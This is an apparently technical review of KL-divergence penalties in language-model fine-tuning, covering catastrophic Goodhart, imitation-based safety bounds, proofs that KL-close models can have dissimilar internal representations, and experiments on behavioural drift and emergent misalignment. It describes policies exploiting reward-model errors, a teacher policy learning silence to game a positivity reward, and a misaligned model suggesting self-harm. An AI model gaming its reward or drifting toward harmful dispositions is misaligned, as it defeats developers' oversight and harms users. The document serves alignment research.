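The rare events so far have been arbitrary, but reinforcement learning favors those that earn reward, and some may earn it because the reward model is wrong. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether a small KL limits the damage. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the reward model's error. The answer depends on how quickly the probability of very high rewards falls off. The reward distribution has a heavy tail if this probability falls off more slowly than any exponential.

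The paper's first theorem states that if rewards under the reference model are heavy-tailed, then for any target M and any ε > 0 there is a distribution with average reward above M and a KL below ε. The proof uses a policy that raises the probability of a reward above some threshold t to c/t, for a constant c. Those responses add at least about c to the average, however high t is. When a policy raises the probability of a rare event from p to a still small q, the KL is about q · ln(q/p). Here q = c/t, and with a heavy tail the KL shrinks to zero as t grows.

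Suppose the reference model's chance of getting a reward above t is 1/t³. Raising the chance of a reward above 10,000 from 10⁻¹² to 0.001 adds about 15 to the average reward and 0.02 nats to the KL. Raising the chance of a reward above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 0.00001 also adds about 15 to the average reward, but only 0.0003 nats to the KL. If the reference model's chance were exp(−t) instead, which is a light tail, raising either chance to the same level as before would add about 10 to the average reward and about 10 nats to the KL.

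Another theorem extends this to language models, assuming the reward depends only on the finished text. If the true value V is light-tailed, its average must approach the reference model's as the KL approaches zero. The proxy reward can then grow without limit without any gain in true value. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. "Catastrophic" here means that training achieves no more than leaving the model alone, not that most responses are harmful. In the construction, nearly all responses stay the same.

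These results do not require the error X to be independent of the true value V, but the reassuring result for light tails does. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper bound, then weakening the penalty makes the true value of the optimal policy grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues doubt that independence holds in practice. They give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of true value but varies only for middling responses. Selecting for ever higher reward then picks out middling responses with large positive errors, so light tails alone do not guarantee that true value keeps growing.

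A reward model with a limited context length has finitely many possible inputs, so its rewards are bounded and cannot literally be heavy-tailed, but they might still behave that way over the relevant range. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores looked roughly normal in most tests, including one on 16,000 texts written by Llama-2-7B-Chat, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The reference model gave the best of these such a low probability that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats, while gaining less than 0.03 in average reward.

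Zhang and colleagues agree that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They therefore created heavy tails artificially, for instance by raising each score to the eighth power while keeping its sign. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these modified rewards and used a stronger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. Under a KL penalty, the stand-in score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference model. In a second experiment, the heavy tails arose from the policy exploiting the reward model. The policy passed raw tokens straight to the reward model and learned to find sequences with abnormally high scores. The stand-in score again rose and then fell. A reward model that looks light-tailed on ordinary text can therefore still give extreme scores to sequences that a policy finds during training.

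Both experiments went better with a Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large probability ratios. At order 2, it is the logarithm of the ratio π/ρ averaged over the policy's outputs. In the earlier example, raising an event's probability from 10⁻¹² to 0.001 adds 0.02 nats of KL but 13.8 nats of this divergence. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes a similar remedy using the chi-squared divergence, which is never smaller than KL. Zhang and colleagues used the same coefficient throughout, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is also never smaller than KL, so some of the improvement in their experiments may come simply from a stricter penalty.

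The theorem shows that bad policies with a tiny KL exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to make both reward and KL grow large. A policy also learns only from responses it samples, and it would practically never sample one with a probability of 10⁻¹². Kwa and colleagues are more worried about training that caps KL or steers it towards a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. With KL fixed, the policy can raise its reward by making rare exploits more extreme, and it may sacrifice true quality to do so.

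### When closeness to a trusted model protects

The same logarithm also supports the case for the penalty. If the reference model gives an outcome probability zero, any policy with finite KL must do so too. If an outcome requires a long series of choices that the reference model would almost never make, each choice adds to the KL. In the last row of the table, a policy with a KL of 10 nats can produce an event that has probability e^-200 under the reference model only 5% of the time. An elaborate scheme to obtain reward that no human author would write down could well be this improbable under the reference model.

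Cohen and colleagues prove that a limit on total variation distance, another common measure of difference, protects much less than a limit on KL. Under a total variation limit, only the actions that maximise the reward become more likely, however improbable they were under the reference model. That makes the limit a poor safeguard if the danger is extreme reward-seeking.

Experiments also show that a KL penalty can protect against errors in ordinary reward models, though other methods sometimes work better. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a policy trained on a standard reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. The penalty became unnecessary once the reward model gave cautious scores to unfamiliar responses. Ackermann and colleagues got better results than with a KL penalty by penalising the size of the gradient, which steers training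 away from narrow peaks in the reward.

The protection a small KL gives is limited by how safe the reference model is. A language model imitates the people who wrote its training text, but it gives some probability to things they would never do. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, while the imitator takes it 5% of the time and otherwise matches the person. The KL from the person to the imitator is only 0.05 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has zero KL from the imitator but infinite KL from the person.

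Cohen and colleagues argue that this gap is widest in new situations. Their theorem concerns an idealised imitator that weighs every computable explanation of its data and favours the simple ones. The imitator gives some probability to the explanation that people behave normally until some unprecedented event and then start maximising the reward, because the data fit that explanation equally well. A policy can exploit this probability. The KL divergence this requires depends on how simply a program can describe the reward and the event, and it does not grow with more training data unless the remaining unprecedented events become more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that their complexity grows extremely slowly.

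An experiment also tested real models, which are not ideal imitators. A policy played a teacher talking to a student, with the base model Mixtral-8x7B as both the student and the reference model. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The policy's total KL divergence from the base model was limited to 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation. With the 20-nat limit, the policy learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. With the 10-nat limit, the policy did this only some of the time. GPT-3.5 rated the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat policy's in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat policy's in 85%.

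Most of the KL came at the start. Once a few silent turns were in the transcript, more silence became likely under the reference model, so continuing added almost no KL. With the same total KL budget, longer conversations had a lower KL per token, but silence was just as common in them as in shorter ones at 10 nats and more common at 20. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think in terms of total KL. The penalty works best against behaviour that stays improbable at every step, and much less well against a simple habit that becomes probable once it has begun.

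They also propose a different reference model, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any explanation of the trusted person's behaviour that the model still rates as plausible. If the true explanation is among these, a KL limit relative to this model is at least as strict as one relative to the person. The lowest probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the model requests help from a human. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

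## Proofs that models close in KL can have dissimilar representations

Because KL divergence is an average, a small value can hide a large change on a rare prompt. But even a small KL on every prompt doesn't guarantee that two models have similar representations. Models with exactly the same output probabilities must, under a mild condition, have last-layer representations that differ only by an invertible linear transformation, such as a rotation. When the probabilities are only very close, there may be no linear transformation that brings the representations anywhere near each other.

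### What exact agreement implies

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) starts from the exact result, which other researchers had proved. It applies to any model that, like a language model, multiplies a representation h by each token's unembedding to get logits and turns those into probabilities.

Suppose two such models represent a prompt as h and h′, and have unembeddings u_i and u′_i for token i. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a normalising term, which is the same for every token. Subtracting the log-probability of one chosen token, token 0, from the log-probabilities of the others therefore removes this term. If the models agree on every probability, they also agree on these differences:

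h · (u_i − u_0) = h′ · (u′_i − u′_0)

If h has m dimensions, take m such equations, one for each of m other tokens. Together they say that

Lᵀh = L′ᵀh′

where the columns of L are the differences u_i − u_0, and the columns of L′ are the corresponding differences in the other model. If L is invertible, then h = Ah′ with A = (L′L⁻¹)ᵀ. The matrix A depends only on the unembeddings, so the same A works for every prompt.

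The mild condition, called diversity, is that the differences between unembeddings and the differences between the representations of different prompts each span all m dimensions. For the unembeddings, this requires more tokens than dimensions. GPT-2 easily meets this requirement, with about 50,000 tokens and on the order of a thousand dimensions.

In the two-token model from the first section, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two coordinates of h, so h = (3, 1) and h = (4, 2) give the same output. Training could add a different multiple of (1, 1) to each prompt's representation without changing any probability, and no linear transformation would undo the result. If the model had a third token with unembedding (−1, 0), moving from (3, 1) to (4, 2) would change the probabilities, because that token's logit would fall from −3 to −4 while the other two rose.

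When diversity holds and the outputs match exactly, the mean CCA between the last layers is 1, and a newly fitted linear probe can read the same properties from either model. CKA can still be low because it is sensitive to stretching. Suppose one model's representations vary equally along two uncorrelated directions, and a second model differs only in that, along one of these directions, its representations are ten times larger and its unembeddings ten times smaller. The two models give the same probabilities, but their CKA is only 0.71.

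### Swapping tokens at almost no cost in KL

Nielsen and colleagues then prove that approximate agreement gives no such guarantee. For any positive KL bound, there are two models within it whose last-layer representations are not linear transformations of each other. An example with four tokens and two dimensions illustrates their construction.

In the original model, the unembeddings all have length ℓ and point in the four compass directions: "cat" east, "horse" north, "truck" west and "bicycle" south. The answer to every prompt is one of these words, and the prompt's representation has length 1 and points the same way as the answer's unembedding. One straight line in this plane separates the animals from the vehicles, and another separates the small things (cat and bicycle) from the large ones (horse and truck).

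To make the rearranged model, swap the unembeddings of "truck" and "bicycle", and move the representations of the truck and bicycle prompts along with them. Each prompt still points straight at its answer, so the answer's logit is still ℓ. Only the logits of the wrong answers have changed. For a truck prompt, they are:

| Token | Logit in the original model | Logit in the rearranged model |
|---|---|---|
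| truck | ℓ | ℓ |
| bicycle | 0 | 0 |
| horse | 0 | −ℓ |
| cat | −ℓ | 0 |

The original model makes "horse" exp(ℓ) times as likely as "cat", and the rearranged model does the reverse. But both words are very unlikely answers in either model, so the disagreement barely affects the KL, which is the same for all four kinds of prompt:

KL = ℓ · (1 − e^−ℓ) / (e^ℓ + 2 + e^−ℓ)

The KL is 0.13 nats at ℓ = 3, 0.00045 at ℓ = 10 and 0.00000004 at ℓ = 20. Lengthening the unembeddings drives the KL towards zero without changing the representations.

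No linear transformation turns the original representations into the rearranged ones. The cat and truck prompts point in opposite directions in the original model but are at right angles in the rearranged one, and a linear transformation would keep them opposite. If the four kinds of prompt are equally common, mean CCA and CKA are both 0.5. A linear probe can still separate animals from vehicles, but it can no longer separate small things from large ones. The small things lie east and west and the large ones north and south, so any straight line puts at least one of the four on the wrong side.

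The general proof takes the same steps. All unembeddings have length ℓ, and each representation makes a smaller angle with one token's unembedding than with any other's. The second model permutes the unembeddings among the tokens. It then places each representation so that its length, and its angle to the top token's unembedding, are as before. In either model, the top token's probability is

p(top) = 1 / (1 + sum of exp(ℓ · ‖h‖ · (cos θ_i − cos θ_top)) over the other tokens i)

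where θ_i is the angle between h and token i's unembedding. Every exponent is negative, so as ℓ grows, p(top) approaches 1 in both models and the top token's contribution to the KL approaches zero. For any other token, the log-ratio of the two probabilities grows at most in proportion to ℓ, but the probability that multiplies it shrinks exponentially. Those contributions vanish too.

Nielsen and colleagues also simulated such pairs. They spaced the unembeddings evenly around a circle, placed each representation nearest to its own label's unembedding, and permuted the labels to make the second model. They then lengthened the unembeddings:

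| Length of the unembeddings | KL (nats) | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The KL falls by almost four orders of magnitude while CCA stays near zero. Their permutation destroyed nearly all linear similarity, whereas the two-token swap described above destroyed half of it.

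As a corollary, if every input has exactly one correct label, two models can both bring their loss arbitrarily close to zero and still have representations that are not linearly related. The researchers saw something similar when they trained ten image classifiers, differing only in their random seeds, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The classifiers had two-dimensional representations, in which each category formed a cluster. "Automobile" was next to "truck" in all ten, and "cat" next to "dog", but "airplane" was next to "bird" in only five. In one classifier "truck" lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in another between "automobile" and "horse". These two classifiers had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean CCA between their representations was only 0.55.

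The researchers suggest that a classifier would lose accuracy by placing easily confused categories far apart, but can arrange the other categories in several equally good ways. This supports the mechanism in the proof. However, the KL between the two classifiers was about 1.1 nats, so this is not an example of dissimilarity at a small KL.

### Why KL misses the difference

Suppose training changes the logit of each token i by a small amount δ_i. The KL is then approximately

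KL ≈ ½ · (sum of p_i · δ_i² − (sum of p_i · δ_i)²)

which is half the variance of the changes, with each token weighted by its probability. If a token with a probability of one in a million has its logit raised by 1, this adds about 0.0000005 nats. The same change to a token with a probability of one half adds about 0.125.

The discrepancy can be more extreme for larger changes. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem with an example that has two outcomes. One model gives the rarer outcome a probability of τ and the other gives it τ². If τ is 0.001, the log-probabilities of that outcome differ by 6.9 and the KL is 0.0059 nats. If τ is one in a million, they differ by 13.8 and the KL is 0.000013 nats. As τ shrinks, the gap in log-probability grows without limit while the KL goes to zero.

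An improbable token's logit tells us as much about the representation h as a probable token's. Each logit is the dot product of h with one token's unembedding, so it measures how far h extends in that direction. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens provides 50,000 such measurements, but when a model is nearly certain of the next token, KL is sensitive to very few of them. In the four-token example, the original model's logits for "cat" and "horse" on a truck prompt show that it places trucks nearer to horses than to cats, but changing these logits barely affects KL.

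Language models are not certain of every token, so the theorem describes an extreme case. When ten next tokens are plausible, a small KL constrains the nine differences between their logits. This leaves most of the representation's thousands of dimensions free on that prompt. But other prompts make other tokens plausible, and all prompts share the same unembeddings, so a small KL over a large and varied set of text constrains the geometry more than it does on any single prompt. The theorem does not determine how much more, so that has to be measured.

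### A distance that does limit dissimilarity

If the trouble is that KL gives improbable tokens so little weight, an obvious remedy is to weight all tokens equally. The 2026 paper does this with the logit distance D:

D² = average over prompts of the sum of (logit_i − logit′_i)² over all tokens i

The definition first subtracts the average logit from every logit on a prompt, because adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. A centred logit equals the token's log-probability minus the average log-probability over the vocabulary, so developers can calculate D from the probabilities of all tokens without looking inside the model. D is therefore still a measure of output divergence, though a much stricter one than KL.

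Nielsen and colleagues (2026) prove that a small logit distance does imply similar last-layer representations:

mean CCA ≥ 1 − D² / (m · μ)

Here m is the number of dimensions, and μ is the variance of the logits along the weakest of the m directions in which they vary. If the reference model's logits barely vary along some direction, μ is tiny and the bound is weak, because a small change in the logits could scramble that direction completely. In the four-token example, D² is 2ℓ² and μ is ℓ², so the bound is zero at every length ℓ, which is consistent with the actual CCA of 0.5. As the unembeddings lengthen, the logit distance grows even though the KL shrinks.

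A second theorem states that if a linear probe can read a concept from one model, then some linear probe on the other model gives nearly the same predictions, with an error at most proportional to D². The paper also introduces a measure of dissimilarity that is zero only if the two models' outputs are identical, and proves a similar bound for it. This measure is stricter than CCA, which compares representations without accounting for how the unembeddings use them. Two models can have a CCA of 1 for both their representations and their unembeddings but still give different outputs.

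The 2025 paper had already proposed another distance with a guarantee of this kind, based on how much the differences in log-probability vary. Its bound is harder to use because it is informative only if the distance is below 1/(2m), which is about 0.00012 for a representation with m = 4,096 dimensions. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were not close enough for it to apply.

KL does limit the logit distance, but only if no token's probability can fall below some floor τ. When both models respect the same floor, and τ is below one third, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) prove that

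2 · KL ≤ D² ≤ (4 · (ln τ)² / τ) · KL

The left side means that a small logit distance always implies a small KL. On the right, the factor in front of the KL is at least 23 million for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and τ can therefore be at most 1/50,000. A KL of 0.01 nats then allows D² to be as large as 234,000, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 2.2 in each logit. With 4,096 dimensions, the bound on CCA would rise above zero only if μ were greater than 57.

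Even this calculation is too generous, because if no token's probability were below 0.00002, every token would have exactly that probability on every prompt, and the model would have learned nothing. Real language models give many tokens far lower probabilities. With a floor of 10⁻¹⁰, the factor is about 21 trillion, so a KL of 0.01 nats allows a D² of about 2 × 10¹¹. But that floor alone limits D² to about 27 million, whatever the KL. The theorem gives a tighter limit only when the KL is below roughly a millionth of a nat.

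A better proof could not reduce this factor much. If two models give a rare outcome probabilities 2τ and τ, its log-probability differs by 0.69 between them however small τ is, but the KL is at most about 1.4τ. The factor must therefore grow at least in proportion to 1/τ. The same is true for the reverse KL and the symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence.

### Distillation with KL and with logits

Knowledge distillation gives a practical test. It trains a student network to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network, usually by minimising the KL from teacher to student. Nielsen and colleagues (2026) compared students trained to minimise this KL with students trained to minimise the sum of either the absolute or the squared differences between their logits and the teacher's. They trained five teachers on each of three datasets, and five students of each type per teacher.

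The simplest dataset consists of points in a plane that belong to seven classes arranged along spirals, and the networks have two-dimensional representations. The second is CIFAR-100, with photographs in 100 categories. Its students were smaller networks than their teachers, but all had 50-dimensional representations. The third, SUB, contains about 38,000 generated images of birds from 33 classes. The table gives results on test data:

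| Dataset | Student's training loss | Label accuracy | KL from teacher (nats) | Mean CCA with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spirals | KL | 99.9% | 0.046 | 0.58 |
| Spirals | absolute logit difference | 99.9% | 0.006 | 0.999 |
| Spirals | squared logit difference | 99.9% | 0.002 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL | 48.0% | 1.29 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | absolute logit difference | 49.2% | 1.33 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-100 | squared logit difference | 49.3% | 1.32 | 0.76 |
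| SUB | KL | 92.9% | 0.645 | 0.42 |
| SUB | absolute logit difference | 92.2% | 0.151 | 0.993 |
| SUB | squared logit difference | 91.9% | 0.173 | 0.994 |

On every dataset, the students reached about the same label accuracy whichever loss they were trained with, but the logit-trained students' representations were much more similar to the teacher's.

The researchers also used the bird images to test whether students preserved concepts. Each image has a second label for one of 33 attributes, such as breast colour or beak shape. The researchers trained the teachers on both labels, so that a linear classifier could identify the attribute as well as the class from the representation. Such a classifier identified the attribute in 92% of test images from the teachers' representations, but in only 6% from the KL-trained students' representations; guessing gives 3%. Its accuracy was 75% for students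 trained on absolute logit differences and 72% for those trained on squared differences.

The researchers then varied the number of dimensions in the students' representations. KL-trained students matched the teacher's label accuracy with only three dimensions, while logit-trained students needed at least six. Adding dimensions hardly improved how well a classifier could predict attributes from the KL-trained students' representations. Evidently, a network can classify these birds without most of the structure in the teacher's ten dimensions, and training on KL did little to make the students reproduce the structure they didn't need.

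These results show that a student trained to match its teacher by KL can fail to reproduce the teacher's linear structure, but they are weaker evidence about models that are already close in KL. On the bird images, the KL-trained students ended up about four times as far from the teacher in KL as the logit-trained ones, so their missing concepts aren't an example of a large internal difference hidden by a small KL. The comparison on CIFAR-100 is fairer because all three kinds of student had nearly the same KL. Mean CCA still ranged from 0.52 to 0.77, so KL did not determine similarity, but a KL of 1.3 nats on a single label is large. The KL-trained students on the spirals come closest to the case in question, with a KL of 0.046 and a CCA of 0.58.

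None of the experiments involved a language model. Nielsen and colleagues (2026) name language models as the next step, and warn that if a teacher's logits for improbable tokens are mostly noise, a student trained to match them will learn to copy that noise.

### From existence proofs to fine-tuned models

The construction proves that dissimilar models with a tiny KL exist, but not that training tends to produce them, and some evidence suggests that it often doesn't. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers of different widths on synthetic data, with 20 random seeds for each width. Wider networks had more similar representations, and their outputs were closer under that paper's proposed distance. The 2026 paper acknowledges that other researchers have found linear similarity between networks trained with cross-entropy, which differs from KL only by a constant. It suggests that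 the early stages of training may help produce this similarity.

The proof also doesn't consider how the two models came about. Each can be any pair of functions that some arbitrarily large network could compute, whereas a policy starts as an exact copy of its reference model. To reach the rearranged model in the four-token example, training would have to move "truck" and "bicycle" past each other. Because the vectors have only two dimensions and a fixed length, the KL would rise during this move. If the two tokens took the shorter way around the circle, they would meet halfway and become equally likely answers. At ℓ = 10, the KL from the reference model would then reach about 4.3 nats on truck and bicycle prompts.

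With a spare third dimension, however, the two can swap places by circling around each other, staying at right angles throughout, and the KL never exceeds 0.00045 nats. Language models have thousands of dimensions, so a KL penalty alone probably does little to prevent such rearrangements. But the penalty doesn't cause them either. The model would leave its starting arrangement only if the reward or the noise in training pushed it along such a path.

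Some fine-tuning methods leave the unembeddings fixed, which rules out permuting them. If the outputs then stay exactly the same and diversity holds, the last-layer representations cannot change, because L and L′ are equal and A is the identity. If the outputs match only approximately, the representations can still change. Suppose ℓ = 10 and training shifts the representation of a truck prompt from (−1, 0) to (−1, 0.5), towards "horse". This moves it by half its original length, but the KL on that prompt is only 0.027 nats. If training shifts some truck prompts and not others, a linear probe could detect the new distinction between them.

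Both papers by Nielsen and colleagues cover only the last layer. To extend the theory to earlier layers, researchers would first need to work out what identical outputs imply about those layers, which is an open problem. Deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices, are simple enough to analyse. A two-layer linear network computes W₂W₁x from an input x, and its hidden representation is W₁x. As with the rotation in the first section, a matching change to W₂ can cancel any invertible linear transformation of this representation. If the hidden layer has more dimensions than the task needs, W₁ can also pass on features of the input that W₂ maps to zero. The hidden layers of two such networks can then differ by more than an invertible linear transformation, even if their outputs are identical on every input.

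*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses two-layer linear networks and simulates nonlinear ones. It finds that networks can compute the same function with different representations. A small KL therefore does not show that the representations are unchanged. The paper also finds that networks can compute different functions with similar representations. In the two-token model, for example, swapping the unembeddings of "yes" and "no" reverses every answer but leaves the representations untouched, so CKA is exactly 1. A high similarity score at one layer therefore does not show that behaviour is unchanged.

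Braun and colleagues also find an exception. Networks that are robust to noise in their parameters have much less freedom in their representations, which must be specific to the task. For example, if a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and the task requires ab = 1, then a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 are equally good solutions. But adding independent noise with a small variance σ² to each weight gives an expected squared error of about σ²(a² + b²) for inputs with variance 1, which is 2σ² for the first solution and 100σ² for the second. If training favors robust solutions, two models with nearly the same outputs may be much more alike inside than the proofs require. Braun and colleagues conclude that similar representations may reflect computational advantages such as robustness, and not only a shared function.

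For developers, these proofs bear most directly on tools that read a model's internals. The original and rearranged four-token models give the same top answer to every prompt, and in any ordinary sense they have the same dispositions. But a probe for size trained on the original model would fail on the half of the rearranged model's prompts that are about trucks and bicycles. The logits of improbable tokens can also affect behaviour if something rules out the usual answer. If a developer's software forbids the word "truck", the original model will answer a truck prompt with "horse" or "bicycle", and the rearranged model with "cat" or "bicycle".

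## Training experiments that vary the KL penalty

The proofs don't establish whether ordinary training produces models that are close to the reference model in KL but differ from it internally. Researchers can study this by training the same model several times with KL penalties of different strengths and comparing each result with the reference model. Most such experiments use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example responses. Plain SFT has no KL penalty, so researchers can add one and raise its strength from zero.

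### Fine-tuning on mathematics and code

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, took four chat models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and trained each on mathematics problems and on programming problems. They compared plain SFT with RLVR on all four models. On two of them, each with 3 billion parameters, they also tried SFT with a KL penalty:

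loss = SFT loss + β · KL(π‖ρ)

The KL covered the full vocabulary at each token position in the training data. They then tested 15 behaviours that the training did not target, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong), stereotyping, acceptance of correction or shutdown, and desire for power.

Plain SFT changed the scores by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and RLVR changed them by an average of 1.5. The SFT changes ranged from −26 to +18 points, and about as many scores improved as worsened. In a statistical test, 47 of 60 scores stayed within five points of the original under RLVR, compared with 32 under SFT.

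The KL penalty reduced the drift under SFT. The table covers 112 more detailed scores from the two 3-billion-parameter models:

| β | Average drift (percentage points) | Scores that shifted | Scores within five points | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 | 33 | 47 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 | 49 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 | 50 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 | 53 |

The strongest penalty halved the average drift, even though it applied only to mathematics and code and the tests covered quite different subjects. A KL penalty can therefore limit changes in behaviour on prompts outside the data it covers. It can limit good changes as well as bad ones, and Elcock and colleagues found that it reversed some improvements.

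The KL penalty does not explain why RLVR changed the models so little, because RLVR used a β of 0.005, a tenth of the weakest penalty in the table. RLVR also used a lower learning rate than SFT and about half as many training steps, which may account for some of the difference. Each combination of model, method and task had only one run.

To look inside the models, the researchers chose seven concepts, such as refusal, sycophancy and power-seeking. For each concept, they collected pairs of inputs that did and did not show it, and recorded the activations at the last input token. The difference between the two mean activations is the concept direction. They measured how far apart the means lay after training, relative to before:

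separation ratio = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ after training / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ before training

A ratio below 1 means the two kinds of input have moved closer together. Plain SFT compressed several concepts, especially refusal and power-seeking, while RLVR left the ratios near 1. Under the KL penalty, the ratios moved back towards 1 as β rose. For one Qwen model trained on mathematics, the ratio for refusal was 0.87 at β = 0.05 and 0.92 at higher values of β.

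Changes in separation also correlated with changes in behaviour across the trained checkpoints:

| Concept | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | −0.95 | −0.98 to −0.88 |
| Refusal | +0.81 | +0.54 to +0.92 |
| Self-awareness | +0.81 | +0.60 to +0.93 |
| Sycophancy | −0.78 | −0.91 to −0.49 |
| Stereotyping | +0.69 | +0.38 to +0.88 |
| Corrigibility | +0.65 | +0.29 to +0.85 |
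| Coordination with other AIs | +0.57 | +0.19 to +0.82 |

The negative signs may only reflect how the researchers scored a behaviour or which way a direction points. All seven correlations were statistically significant, but changes in separation account for about 90% of the variance in power-seeking scores and only about a third of the variance in coordination scores. Checkpoints from the same run are not independent, so the true confidence intervals are probably wider. A longer or more aggressive run would change both the separation and the behaviour, which could produce a correlation even if neither caused the other.

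The ratio is a narrow measure of internal change because it depends only on the distance between two means. If training rotated a concept direction without changing its length, the ratio would stay at 1. The behavioural scores for power-seeking, self-awareness, corrigibility and coordination are also limited, because the model chose between two written answers. This tests its stated preferences rather than what it would do when acting on its own.

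Contrary to the general pattern, some behaviours worsened early in SFT and then partly recovered, including sycophancy in one run. Even during the recovery, the model's representations kept moving further from the original ones at each checkpoint. Elcock and colleagues suggest that early updates disturb many features at once, and that later, more task-specific updates let some of the displaced behaviours return.

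This result suggests that a recovered benchmark score is not reliable evidence that training has undone an internal change. It is weaker evidence about KL, because a recovered score doesn't imply a small KL. Two models can be equally sycophantic on average while giving quite different answers. Some of the growing distance may also have been harmless, like the rotation in the first section.

### Stopping harmful behaviour from spreading

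A harder test for the penalty is training data that pushes the model towards a bad trait. A chat model fine-tuned on narrow harmful examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, sometimes starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. One model trained on insecure code suggested self-harm in response to an everyday lifestyle question.

In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to prevent emergent misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice, with 5,400 examples of each. They then asked the models 24 open-ended general questions, and another language model judged the answers. They also tested the models on held-out questions from the training domain. Harmful answers to these questions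 stood in for whatever a customer wants to teach a model, so a good defence would preserve them.

Their KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.1 and used the same data as the fine-tuning. A second defence, LDIFS, penalised internal change directly. It charged the model for the squared distance between its activations and those of the original model, at every fifth layer and every token. A third added a vector associated with an "evil" persona to the activations during training, so that the weights had less reason to move in that direction. A fourth mixed in 5% of harmless examples, chosen because misaligned models found them much less probable than the aligned model did. The figures are averages over the four datasets:

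| Defence | Harmful answers to general questions | Harmful answers in the training domain | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Penalty on activations (LDIFS) | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Selected harmless data | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

The KL penalty removed over 90% of the harmful answers to general questions but also nearly half of those in the training domain. The results were similar for a 32-billion-parameter model, where the penalty reduced harmful answers to general questions from 35% to 2.5% after training on medical advice.

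No penalty strength stopped harmful answers from spreading to general questions while preserving them on medical questions. For the smaller model trained on medical advice, a coefficient of 0.03 preserved all of the harmful medical answers, but 10% of general answers were still harmful. At 0.3, harmful general answers disappeared, but harmful medical answers also fell from 52% to 7%, which is unsurprising because the penalty applied to the medical examples.

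The penalty on activations had no visible effect, but this does not show that restraining outputs works better than restraining internals. The coefficients may have been too low. Even at the highest one tested, 1.0, the model gave harmful answers in the training domain as often as it did without the penalty, and a penalty that constrained the activations appreciably would probably have slowed that learning too. Squared distance is also poorly suited to the problem, because it counts small shifts very lightly. Moving every activation by 5% of its length adds only 0.25% of the squared length to the distance, but it might be enough to introduce a new disposition if all the activations moved in the same harmful direction.

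The KL penalty impeded useful learning much more on some tasks than on others. Kaczér and colleagues trained the model on altered arithmetic in which, for example, "+" means multiply and "×" means add. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%, where it had been before training. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the model scored 45% with the penalty and 42% without it.

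The coefficient alone does not explain the arithmetic result. Suppose the reference model gives the right token a probability of one in a million. Raising it to 0.9 lowers the SFT loss by 13.7 nats and adds about 12 nats of KL, which a coefficient of 0.1 reduces to a penalty of 1.2. Learning the new rule should therefore lower the total loss by about 12.5 nats. One possible explanation is that the code summed the KL over tokens but averaged the SFT loss, which would make the effective penalty much stronger. For this reason, penalty coefficients from different studies may not be comparable.

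In reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 66% to 91% without a KL penalty. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.1 it reached 88%, with β = 0.3 it reached 78%, and with β = 1 it fell to 61%.

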